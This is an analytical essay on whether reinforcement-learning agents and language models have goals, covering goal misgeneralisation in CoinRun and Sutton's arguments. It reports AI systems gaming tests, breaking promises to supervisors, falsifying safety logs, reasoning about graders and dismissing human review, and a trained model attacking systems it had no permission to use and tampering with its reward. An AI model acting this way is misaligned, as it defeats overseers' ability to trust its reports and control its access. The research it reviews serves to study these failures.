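Animals have no designer whose preferences could define their goals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts Bowling and colleagues' theorem but argues that a biological agent's final goal is to persist long enough to replicate, and that this is a different kind of goal from those the reward hypothesis was meant to capture. If we say that a squirrel prefers histories in which it survives, we must either justify this by something about the squirrel or treat the preference as a formal description of what natural selection favours.

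A ranking that meets all five conditions needn't be a desire. For example, we could rank histories of the five-square game by how many times the counter moves up. A reward of 1 for each upward move expresses this ranking perfectly, even if no person or machine cares about those moves. People also often want things without having such orderly preferences. Bowling and colleagues mention experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which found that people's choices depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model, but reply that how people behave is a separate matter from how a goal can be expressed, and that their theorem assumes goals that can be expressed rationally. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it means that the theorem is about orderly rankings and not about wanting.

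Researchers who use reward to measure intelligence without mentioning desires therefore have to choose a ranking to measure it against. They can use Alice's, but proving that a reward fits her preferences does not show whether Bob has come to share them.

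## Whether trained agents pursue reward or something else

An agent can learn to pursue something other than what its designer wants, even when the training reward matches the designer's aim exactly. The best-known example involves CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

### The coin moves

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play CoinRun from the pixels on the screen. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin, which ended the game. A program generated levels that varied too much for the networks to succeed by memorising moves, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

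The trained agents played these levels well. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their skills in the new levels but didn't pursue the intended goal.

The problem is easy to miss from scores alone. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin 59.13% of the time. But it kept moving right when it passed a coin, and the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. A baseline agent collected the coin 55.50% of the time, and the small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

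Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agents were heading for by letting them walk through the end wall. Agents reached the wall 114 times, and each time they went through and kept going, which suggests that they had learned to go right rather than to reach the wall. The value function, trained alongside the policy, pointed to a different goal. It rated positions next to the wall highest, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The agents therefore walked away from the positions that their own value function rated best. Anyone who thinks that a goal is a state inside the agent has to decide whether the policy or the value function contains it, and neither was tracking the coin.

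### One training run, two possible goals

The reward in training couldn't have taught the agents to prefer the coin to the end of the level. Compare two rules that an engineer might write:

- Coin rule: pay 10 for touching the coin.
- End rule: pay 10 for reaching the place at the far right where the coin always is.

In every training level, both rules give a reward of 0 at each step except the last, when they give 10. Training uses only these rewards, so the two rules produce the same update after every game. If both runs begin with the same weights and random choices, they end with identical networks.

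If an agent's goal is its reward, one of these networks has the goal of getting coins and the other has the goal of reaching the end. Yet both would make the same moves in any level anyone could build. The rewards differ in the engineer's code, but that difference never affected either network.

More varied training can separate the two goals. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough to train agents that could find coins anywhere. Running past the coin in such levels earns no reward, so the reward helps show which goal the designer meant.

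This works only for alternatives that the training happens to rule out. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. In a third game, agents trained in mazes where keys were scarce and earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. When keys were plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless. They seem to have learned to pursue keys, a means to reward, for their own sake.

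### Did the agent just fail?

Someone who defines an agent's goal as its reward can reply that the CoinRun agent's goal was always the coin, and that the agent failed to reach it when the coin moved. This reply makes sense to an engineer who wants coins and has to decide whether to use the agent. Langosco and colleagues also need the original reward to call the behaviour a misgeneralisation, since the agent scores badly only by that standard.

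But agents can fail in different ways. Langosco and colleagues applied Orseau and colleagues' test for agents and devices to policies that had learned to reach one fixed square in a grid. When they moved the target, one policy reliably went to its old position, and the test gave a probability of over 99.9% that this policy was an agent. Another policy had memorised a route and got stuck when it started from a different square, and the test gave it a probability of about 7%. Both fail at the official goal, so we can't predict from failure alone that the first will keep finding its way to the old square.

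The reply also implies that one of the two identical CoinRun networks fails and the other succeeds, even though they make the same moves. That is coherent if "goal" means the task somebody set, but it doesn't describe what the network is trying to do.

### Three explanations of a high score

The CoinRun agent scores badly in new situations because it pursues the wrong thing. Reward hacking is a different problem, common in language models, in which a system scores highly without doing the job properly. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight kinds of task in which a model could score highly by doing something unintended. Every model did this at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings, with Grok 4 having the highest rates and Claude models the lowest. Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the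 rates substantially. Changes made when running the models lowered the rates but did not eliminate the problem.

Suppose a model that is supposed to repair a program edits the tests so that the broken program passes. There are at least three possible explanations:

- It aims at its score. It expects the edit to satisfy whatever is grading it, and would do something else if it expected that to score better.
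- It has a habit. Edits like this scored well in training, so training made them more likely, and the model now makes them whether or not they will score.
- It misread the task. It thinks the user wants passing tests by any means.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues show that training on reward contributes to the behaviour, but we would expect this under any of these explanations.

A system can exploit a scorer's mistakes even if no part of it has learned to do so. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, discusses best-of-N sampling, where a scorer picks the answer that users see. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a flattering phrase, and the scorer wrongly ranks those answers above all others. With one answer, users see the phrase 1% of the time. With 100 answers to choose from, they see it 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of the time, although the model is no more likely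 to include it in any given answer. Wahi also reports that in a working product, an automatic revision to a model's instructions raised a judge's approval rate for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions used the vocabulary the judge favoured, but the model's precision at finding defects didn't change.

### Turner's reply, and what would refute it

Turner argued in 2022 that training on reward wouldn't generally produce agents that value reward above everything else. When language models began to hack their rewards regularly, some readers thought this refuted him. He replied in a follow-up essay that almost all of this hacking is a matter of finding unintended ways to do well, which his original argument didn't rule out, rather than caring about the reward itself.

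As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gradually led a Claude model towards opportunities to edit its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. A model that mainly pursued reward should have done it far more often.

Turner also argues that a model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it pursues reward. A model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in its training text. It may also be pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

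Turner therefore proposes a stricter standard. A system would have to prefer a higher reward to finishing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and this tendency would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning. He predicts that this won't happen.

This standard is reasonable for the claim that a model wants the reward number, but too strict for the broader question of whether a model aims at its score. A student can care about getting a good mark without trying to break into the examiner's computer. Most of the evidence since Turner's reply is about this broader aim.

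### Models that think about their graders

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied OpenAI's o3 model during a stretch of reinforcement learning before any safety training. They found that "metagaming", which is reasoning about how a scenario is graded or monitored when the scenario doesn't mention this, increased during training. On alignment tests, the share of cases in which the model remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also searched more often for a grader that it assumed was in its environment.

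In one test that gives the model an incentive to falsify safety logs, talk of oversight rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

A simple habit of cheating doesn't easily explain these transcripts, because the model reasons about what various possible graders might reward. In one, it discusses what to tell a safety board "to maximize final reward". But reasoning about graders doesn't necessarily determine what a model does. In the same scenario, this reasoning became more common during training, while the rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the reason for a misaligned action can't be read directly from the transcript. They also found very little successful reward hacking during this part of training.

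After safety training, the finished o3 metagamed in 2.7% of the log-falsification cases, down from 54.9%, and misbehaved in 0.7% of them, down from 95.2%. It may have become honest for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

### Changing what the model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using invented documents to change models' beliefs about graders, which let them measure what a model did and not just what it wrote. The documents had to say that the grader and another authority wanted different things, because when the first ones described only one authority's preferences, models inferred that the others agreed. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

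In their clearest test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish its coding task only by using the tool. In one set of documents, graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses this. Højmark and colleagues tried both on an early and a late version of o3 from the same stretch of training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied. These are the rates at which the models broke their promise:

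| Version of o3 | Believes graders reward finishing | Believes graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A habit of breaking promises doesn't explain the late model's results, since a habit shouldn't nearly disappear when the model learns something new about graders. Misreading the task doesn't explain them well either, because the documents that produced the 87% described a leadership that demanded honesty. These results are the best evidence that a language model from a real training run was aiming at its score.

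The result has limits. The late model already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the main effect came from the belief that graders reward honesty. All the data on o3 come from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. However, a general increase in suggestibility is unlikely, because when Højmark and colleagues measured coding style on 14 sets of tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew during o3's training, while their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve a grader.

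They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. Reversing which loop style the grader was said to prefer changed how often OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b used the favoured style by 33 percentage points before this training and 86 points after it. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the model had apparently learned something broader than that way of cheating. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the figure rose only from 2 points to 15. It may have learned mostly a habit of editing tests, or documents about OpenAI's graders may have had little relevance to a model from another company.

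None of the graders in the documents existed, and following their preferences earned the models nothing. The late o3 acted on a false belief about what would score well. So even a model that aims at reward does so not by definition but because of something it acquired in training, which the early o3 had much less of.

Other experiments have looked inside models for what they pursue. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader, and that suppressing it changes the model's behaviour and lowers its reward in training. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* reports that pushing an open-weight Qwen model's activations towards the idea of an automated grader and away from a human one changed the amount of reward hacking.

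### A model trained to cheat

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic created a more extreme case by training a large Claude model on 80 environments they knew it could cheat in. They consider this a plausible stand-in for what would happen if a company made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, went well beyond the cheating it had practised. In simulated security tests, it tried to steal the answers by attacking computer systems it had no permission to touch, even after describing one target as real. It would also tamper with its own reward function, and its written reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader. The model it started from never made such attacks. Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when no misbehaviour would have raised its score.

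A collection of habits is unlikely to produce long, unfamiliar plans that appear only when there is a score to gain. The model is also unlikely to have misread its instructions, since in one of the tests they put outside systems off limits. The willingness to tamper with reward is the most direct challenge to Turner, but it doesn't meet his standard, because a model can be willing to tamper without reliably preferring a higher reward to a finished task. A model that steals an answer key may also still be pursuing correct answers rather than reward.

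### The case for habits

The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist argues that habit explains much of the behavior people see in everyday use. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Some Claude models, for example, tend to exaggerate how well a job has gone. A user can easily get the model to acknowledge that the user dislikes this, but can hardly ever get it to stop. If the model were trying to satisfy the user, or even a gullible judge standing in for the user, that information should change its behavior.

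One of the metagaming researchers objected that Højmark and colleagues had shown models adapting to what they believe graders want. Nostalgebraist had already accepted that result, and thinks the same model can either adapt to graders or act on reflex, depending on whether its situation resembles a graded exercise. This fits Hacker-Opus, whose misbehaviour also depended on the presence of a grader. A commenter doubted that reflexes and aims are sharply distinct, because more varied training would make the reflexes respond to more features of the situation. If they responded to enough features, they would be hard to tell apart from an aim.

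### An experiment to separate the explanations

Two changes could distinguish the three explanations of why the model edits its tests. One is to tell the model clearly that the user doesn't want the tests edited, while leaving it confident that the edit will score well. The other is to keep the user's instructions the same but convince the model that the edit will no longer score well.

| Explanation | User forbids the edit | Edit no longer scores |
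|---|---|---|
| Aims at its score | Keeps editing | Stops |
| Has a habit | Keeps editing | Keeps editing |
| Misread the task | Stops | Keeps editing |

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tests a small version of the first change. A model has to output a number, and a hint about the grading favours a number that goes against the instructions. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early one, and could decode it even from an obscure programming language. It still sometimes followed the hint after being told, with increasing emphasis, that nobody wanted this. When threatened with human review, it sometimes decided that the threat was a bluff. It could also convince itself that the developers secretly intended it to use the hint, so some of this behaviour may still come from misreading what they wanted.

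This game also comes close to the choice Turner asks for, since following the hint earns a score and leaves the task undone. But choosing a number is a very small task, and the model only tried to earn the reward, without interfering with its calculation.

Højmark and colleagues have made the second kind of change, but they measured promise-breaking and coding style. The most useful missing experiment would be to convince Redwood's models that editing the tests no longer earned reward, then check whether they stopped. It would need a way to confirm that the models had absorbed the new belief. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this didn't change how the effects of learning to hack spread to other behaviour. If a model kept editing its tests after such training, it might be acting out of habit,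 or the documents might not have changed what it believed.

Neither change would show whether a model that aims at its score wants the score for its own sake or as a means to something else. In the discussion of the number game, one commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term aim wouldn't reveal that aim by acting on such an obvious hint. The reply was that o3 had not yet had safety training, so it had no reason to think that openly chasing a score would have bad consequences for it.

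## Whether a language model has goals after training ends

Asking what o3 ultimately wants assumes that a language model can have goals, which Sutton denies. He explained why in Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, again relying on McCarthy's definition of intelligence. Under that definition, a system without goals is "just a behaving system", however well it behaves.

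Patel replied that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton disagreed, and during the interview he gave three separate reasons for thinking that they have none:

1. Predicting text doesn't change the world. Tokens arrive and the model predicts them, but its predictions have no influence on what arrives.
2. Nothing in the normal use of a model determines which answer is right. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that gets reward. A chatbot says something and gets no feedback about whether it was the right thing to say.
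3. A model doesn't learn from surprise. It can describe what it expects a user to say next, but if the user says something else, the model stays the same.

Patel's best counterexample was a model that had recently reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton answered that mathematics is more like ordinary planning than like learning how the physical world works. He said that in mathematics, models can have the goal of finding a proof, and "they are in some way given that goal".

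This is a big concession. If a language model can have the goal of finding a proof, then being a language model doesn't prevent a system from having goals, and Sutton has to explain what is missing in other cases. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with him and the co-founder of his new company, Oak Lab, he argued that programs can plan in Go and in mathematics because people already know the rules for getting from one position or proof step to the next. He thinks nobody has yet built a system that learns such rules for itself and then plans with them.

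That may be why mathematics is easier for machines, but it doesn't explain why only mathematical systems should have goals. A lost tourist without a map still has the goal of getting back to the hotel.

### What a prediction changes

Sutton's first argument is right about pre-training. Suppose the training text includes the sentence "The train leaves at noon". Whatever probability the network gives to "noon", the next token it receives is "noon", because somebody has already written the sentence. Butlin made a similar point about the image classifier AlexNet, whose answers never affected which picture came next.

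Patel accepted that next-token prediction isn't a goal about the external world. In a follow-up, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, he argued that imitation is really reinforcement learning with a very short horizon. Each episode lasts one token, and the reward depends on how well the model predicted it. This is a reasonable way to describe the mathematics, but it supports Sutton's position more than Patel's, because a model trained this way is never rewarded for producing a token that leads to a better result later.

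Another reason to doubt that a finished model aims to predict tokens is that such a model could make its own output almost perfectly predictable by repeating one word forever, and chatbots don't usually do this. The first stage of training scored the model on next-token prediction, but that is a poor guide to what the model does afterwards.

The argument doesn't work for a model that is producing text, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. A model that starts a puzzle by writing "Let x be the number of apples" will probably continue with algebra. If the final answer is right, reinforcement learning after pre-training raises the probability of both the answer and the tokens that led to it, so a model can learn to set up an equation because equations tend to produce right answers. Patel describes this stage as making an imitator into "a coherent agent with goals", though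 he adds that it might not work.

The argument is weaker still for agents. Some of an agent's tokens are commands that create files, send messages or delete backups, and they have the same effect whether a person or a model types them. Even a model trained only to imitate could change the world this way if somebody connected it to a computer. But its training would not have selected those commands for their effects, so Sutton would still have some reason to call it a mimic.

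### Whether there is a right answer

Sutton repeated his second argument several times in 2026. In a lecture at MIT in May, he said that an intelligent agent "has to be able to tell herself that it's doing well", according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). At a conference in China in July, he argued that language models have no reward signal, so they can't know whether an action is good or bad, according to the Chinese news report *图灵奖得主重磅发言* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

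Models normally receive no reward in use, but pursuing a goal doesn't require reward. Someone doing a crossword without the printed solution is still trying to find the right answers, even though they get no reward for a correct word. They can also check some of their answers by seeing whether the letters match where words cross.

Sutton accepts that an evaluation can come from something other than a reward. In his 2026 speech *AI Creativity and Discovery*, he argues that discovery requires trying many things, evaluating them and keeping the best. The evaluation may come from a person who picks one of several pictures, or from a clear objective such as checkmate or a proof. He criticizes models that have learned only from examples because they have no way to evaluate their output when they run. He acknowledges that developers have taken some language models beyond this, and he lists Claude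 Code, Anthropic's programming agent, among the systems capable of "true discovery". The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* explains the difference by noting that code either passes or fails its tests.

Suppose a user gives a programming agent some broken software and tells it to make all twelve tests pass without editing them. The agent runs the tests, and nine pass. It changes a function, and ten pass. After another change only eight pass, so the agent undoes it. The agent's weights stay the same throughout, but it uses the number of passing tests to decide which changes to keep. It can therefore tell how well it is doing in the sense that Sutton required at MIT.

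Prompts differ in how much of a goal they set. "Reply in French" specifies how to write, and the model can comply one word at a time. "Get my landlord to return my deposit" specifies an outcome but not a method. A chatbot that writes a single letter to the landlord never receives feedback on whether it worked. Sutton's argument is most convincing in cases like this.

Even so, a lawyer who wrote the same letter and then moved abroad would never find out whether it worked either, and we would still say the lawyer had been trying to recover the deposit. Feedback helps an agent succeed and helps observers work out what it is trying to do, but trying seems to require only that some standard guides the agent's choices. The lawyer's standard is an idea of what persuades landlords. A frozen model may contain something comparable, since Han and colleagues found a direction inside language models that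 tracked whether their answers to mathematics questions were correct.

### What a model does when it is surprised

On the third argument, Patel and Sutton mostly talked past each other. Patel pointed out that a model can answer when asked what a user is likely to say next. Sutton said that this is only an answer to a question, and that the model won't be surprised if the user says something different. Patel then described models that abandon an approach to a math problem halfway through, write that it was wrong, and start again. He also suggested that next-token prediction literally means predicting what comes next and updating on the surprise. Sutton answered that a model's next token is its action, not the world's response to that action.

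The distinction is good, but Sutton overstates it. Pre-training text is full of conversations, so a model learns to predict replies as well as remarks. When a user types an unexpected answer, the network can calculate that each word was improbable, but it can't change its weights as a result.

By 2026, Sutton was mostly emphasizing this last point. He told Sequoia Capital that when a language model talks to people, "the weights never change". *图灵奖得主萨顿清华开炮* (黄, 2026) reports that at Tsinghua University on 3 December he called such models "learned machines" rather than "learning machines". His co-founder, Khurram Javed, gives a more exact account, in which new text in a conversation changes the model's state. The model has already learned to respond differently in different states, so its next prediction changes even though it has learned nothing new.

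An agent that has to install a program might try the usual command, be refused permission, find a folder it can write to and install the program there. In a new session tomorrow, it will probably try the usual command first again. Sutton's argument correctly implies that the agent will repeat this mistake, but it doesn't show that the agent had no goal in the first session, when it responded to the unexpected refusal by looking for another way to install the program.

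Adding reinforcement learning doesn't answer the argument, because developers freeze the weights again afterwards. Putting a goal in the prompt doesn't answer it either. But some models' weights do change in response to use. Javed mentions Tab, a code-completion model that the software company Cursor updates in batches using data from many users. If a system needed changing weights to have a goal, Tab would be a better candidate for having one than an agent with frozen weights that spends a day repairing a program. That is hard to believe, since Tab mostly suggests how to finish what a programmer is typing.

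Javed gives another example of the difference between goals and learning. People who lose proprioception, the sense of where their body is, can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. They presumably want to walk from the beginning, which is why they practice for years. Learning gives them a new way to achieve a goal they already had.

Patel makes a related complaint about the term "world model". He argues that if we refuse to apply the term to a language model however much the model knows, we are defining a world model by how we think it must be built instead of by what it can do. We could define "goal" the same way if we decide in advance that only continual learning can produce one.

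### A chess program that gets no reward

The chess program from the earlier discussion of desire no longer learns or receives rewards once its engineers have frozen the weights and deleted the code that calculated them. When it looks ahead, it assumes that its opponent will choose the best reply.

Suppose a chess program can either capture a knight, reaching a position it rates at 0.6, or sacrifice its queen. In one game, the opponent has two possible replies to the sacrifice, and both allow checkmate. In another game, an extra pawn gives the opponent a third reply, which escapes the attack.

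| Game | Value after each reply to the sacrifice | Sacrifice is worth | Capture is worth | Program plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the pawn | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.6 | Sacrifice |
| With the pawn | 1, 1, −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.6 | Capture |

The program gives up its most valuable piece when doing so forces checkmate, and keeps it when the opponent can escape. Saying that it is still aiming at checkmate explains both choices. The 1 in the table is a value that the program calculates to choose a move. It isn't a reward, because nothing learns from it.

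Suppose a new owner enters the program in a tournament that pays $100 to whoever gets checkmated. The program will keep checkmating its opponents and never win the money. Its aim is therefore the one it acquired in training, which still guides its moves, and not whatever its present owner wants or whatever earns a payment now.

Sutton would find it difficult to deny that a system can still have a goal after the reward stops. AlphaZero played its published matches after training, with its weights fixed. He told Patel he was impressed that it would patiently sacrifice pieces for a better position. If a goal ended when the reward did, AlphaZero would have had no goal in any of those games.

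The chess program is an imperfect comparison for language models. It has an explicit search procedure and a rule that detects checkmate, so we know what guides it. A language model has neither, although it can write out several plans and compare them. The chess program shows that a frozen system without reward can have a goal, but not that every frozen system has one.

A person who can no longer form new memories can also still want things, but this comparison is less complete. A woman with severe amnesia who fills the kettle to make tea still gets thirsty and enjoys the tea, so unlike the chess program, she still has something like reward. People with amnesia can also often pick up new habits and skills.

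### Given goals and goals of one's own

When Sutton said that mathematical models are "given" their goal, he may have meant that being given a goal doesn't really count as having one. Having a goal is different from having a goal of one's own, and both are different from being able to acquire new goals. The chess program has a goal, because checkmate guides its moves. It can't acquire a new one, since its weights are fixed and it has no other way to take one in. Whether checkmate is its own goal depends on what "own" means.

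If an agent's own goals are those that nobody gave it, the chess program has none, because engineers chose its reward. But this standard is very strict, and a servant who spends all day on someone else's errands can still be clever. McCarthy's definition doesn't specify whose goals an intelligent system has to achieve. Sutton doesn't seem to require self-chosen goals either. He told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary, and in his speech on discovery he said that fully autonomous AI needs an "explicit provided goal". He ended that speech by urging people to share their goals with AI scientists.

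Sutton wants agents to set problems for themselves as they pursue reward. At MIT he showed a video of a baby moving from one toy to another. He described the baby as trying to make a sound happen again, a task nobody had given it. His proposed design, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), would let an agent invent its own sub-problems, though he acknowledges that he can't yet show large-scale examples. The designer would still choose the reward, and therefore the agent's final aim.

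Programming agents already do a little of this. An agent that has to speed up a website may decide to find the slowest page first. Unlike the baby, the agent loses what it learns when the session ends, unless something saves it.

"Own" could also mean that the agent keeps the goal under pressure. By this standard, many goals that come from prompts are barely the model's own. A model will try to sell cars or try to talk people out of buying them, depending on its prompt. The chess program's goal is much firmer, since no one can persuade the program to stop pursuing checkmate. It seems strange that such a simple program would own its goal more fully than a chatbot does, but researchers can at least test firmness. Some language models also have aims that are hard to change. In the number game described earlier, o3 sometimes followed the grading hint even after being told firmly that nobody wanted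 this.

A frozen language model can take on a temporary goal from each new prompt, and it can keep a goal for longer if it can save notes. Suppose an agent saves a note that reads "Tomorrow, fix the login page", and the next day's session begins by loading it. The agent has kept its goal overnight if we count its files as part of it, but if the agent is just the network, it has received a new instruction. Sutton's demand for continual learning is more convincing as a point about keeping goals over time than about having them at all, because a note can only help the network use abilities it already has.

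### The thermostat again

Sutton's denial is hard to reconcile with his 2020 commentary, where he said that having a goal depends on whether an observer does better to think about a system's outcomes than about its mechanisms. He told Patel that you can't look at a system and say it has a goal if it is "just sitting there predicting". That makes having a goal sound like a fact about the system, which an observer could get wrong.

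The first of his three arguments can be made consistent with the 2020 standard. A network that only predicts existing text doesn't bring anything about, so an observer gains little by thinking about outcomes. But the user of a programming agent will predict much more by thinking "it's trying to get the tests to pass" than by studying billions of weights, so by the 2020 standard the agent has that goal for that user.

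The other two arguments fit badly because they concern reward and changing weights, which are part of how a system works. An ordinary thermostat never receives a reward or learns from a surprise, yet Sutton uses it as an example of something that has a goal for a homeowner. Lacking reward and learning therefore shouldn't disqualify a language model either.

He could avoid the conflict by accepting that the models have goals but denying that they are intelligent. At Tsinghua he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by adapting behaviour, and under that definition a frozen model could have goals without being intelligent. But it's unclear what counts as adapting. If it requires new weights, AlphaZero wasn't intelligent when it played its matches, but if changing plans in response to an opponent is enough, a programming agent that changes its plan after a failed test also adapts.

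### The character and the model

Someone can also accept that a model's output contains goals but attribute them to the character the model is portraying. An actor playing Macbeth doesn't share the character's wish to be king. Similarly, the helpful assistant in a chat window may be a part the model has learned to play.

This account explains some behaviour very well. If a user asks for a scene in which two people haggle over a used car, the buyer will try to lower the price and the seller will try to keep it up. One network writes both parts, so we should not attribute either character's goals to the network. Gilg and colleagues' experiments also fit this account, since a prompt that introduced an evil character reversed how harmful and harmless tasks scored along Gemma's internal direction.

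The account is less satisfying for agents. An actor who plays a burglar only pretends to open a safe. If he opens a real safe and takes real money, it doesn't matter much that he stayed in character. Similarly, a model might play a buyer while it controls a bank account and writes to actual sellers. The buyer's goal then explains why money moves, and only the model, running with the prompt that gives it this role, can carry out that goal.

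People who disagree about whether the model has goals may disagree less than they seem to. A goal can belong to a character the model plays, in that it comes from the prompt and disappears with it, and still be a state of the running system that causes real events. Someone who says the model has no goals may only mean that the weights have no goal that persists across all the characters they can produce.

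Whether a language model has a goal that persists across the roles it plays is a question for experiments. An actor usually has the same reasons for performing in every role, such as wanting to be paid. A language model may have nothing like this. But if a concern for what graders reward turned up in every role it played, that concern would belong to the model even on the role-play account. Højmark and colleagues found such a concern across several kinds of task, though they didn't compare characters.

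### Success on long tasks

At the time of Sutton and Patel's interview, models could complete only much shorter tasks than they can now. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon had doubled every four months in METR's original results, and the update, which added much longer tasks, found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. If horizons kept doubling every four months, they grew about elevenfold in the 14 months after the interview.

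The exact number of hours is less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied METR's assumptions about how long people take and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a model's estimated horizon were 10 hours, for example, the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours, and even four hours of skilled work would be hard to complete without a goal.

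Suppose a task takes 200 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and corrects nothing has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of success. To succeed half the time without correcting anything, it would have to get each step right about 99.65% of the time. A less accurate agent can succeed that often only by noticing and correcting some of its mistakes, which means comparing what has happened with what the task requires.

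This is good evidence that the model has a goal, if a goal is a way of predicting behaviour. Nobody can list in advance the commands an agent will use over such a long task, but an observer who knows the task can predict a lot about the result. That prediction will be wrong about half the time for tasks at the model's horizon, so the evidence is better for shorter tasks, where the model nearly always succeeds.

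Correcting mistakes is weaker evidence that the agent represents an outcome internally. It suggests that something in the agent stands for the finished job, but the agent can also look back at the prompt at every step, and a very reliable set of habits might get through some tasks without any such state. Researchers would learn more by changing the required outcome halfway through and checking whether the agent redirected all its remaining work.

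If a goal is a reward signal, completing a long task shows how well the model does by METR's standards, which is all that an operational definition of intelligence needs. It doesn't show that the model was trying to maximise its score, which METR calculates for its own purposes. When a model overcomes obstacles for hours, that strengthens the case that it has desires if desire is a disposition to act, but not if desire involves pleasure, because the model could do all that work without enjoying it.

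METR's results also partly support Sutton. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has worked best in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and it is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. We would expect this pattern from Sutton's second argument, since a model designing an evaluation gets little feedback on whether the design is good. This is a reason to doubt the model's judgement, but it doesn't show that the model lacks goals, because people with poor judgement have goals too.

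## What tests of goal-directed behaviour in language models have found

A model may do a task badly because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't use the skill it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes tests designed to distinguish the two. It defines goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", so a model with limited abilities can still get the top score if it uses them fully.

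### Measuring blocks

The tests take place in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model acts by writing commands, for example to measure a block or stack it on another. Each measurement has a random error, typically about 0.8 cm for a block 8 cm tall, but the average of four measurements is typically off by only 0.4 cm. The model is told that repeated measurements help, and its instructions set no limit on how many it can take.

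In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Everitt and colleagues first gave each model the measuring on its own and recorded how far its estimates were from the true heights. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks it believes are tallest. This predicts how well the model would do if it measured as carefully while building as it did when measuring was its only job. The score compares the prediction, P, with the model's actual result, A, and the result of stacking blocks at random, R:

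Goal-directedness = (A − R) / (P − R)

With four blocks, a random pair is 15 cm tall on average, and the tallest pair is 17 cm. Suppose the simulation predicts that one model's towers will average 16.8 cm, but they average 16.35 cm. The model gains 1.35 cm over random pairs instead of the predicted 1.8 cm, so it scores 1.35/1.8 = 0.75. A second model is worse at measuring, so the simulation predicts an average of only 16.2 cm. Its towers match that prediction, so it scores 1, even though they are shorter than the first model's.

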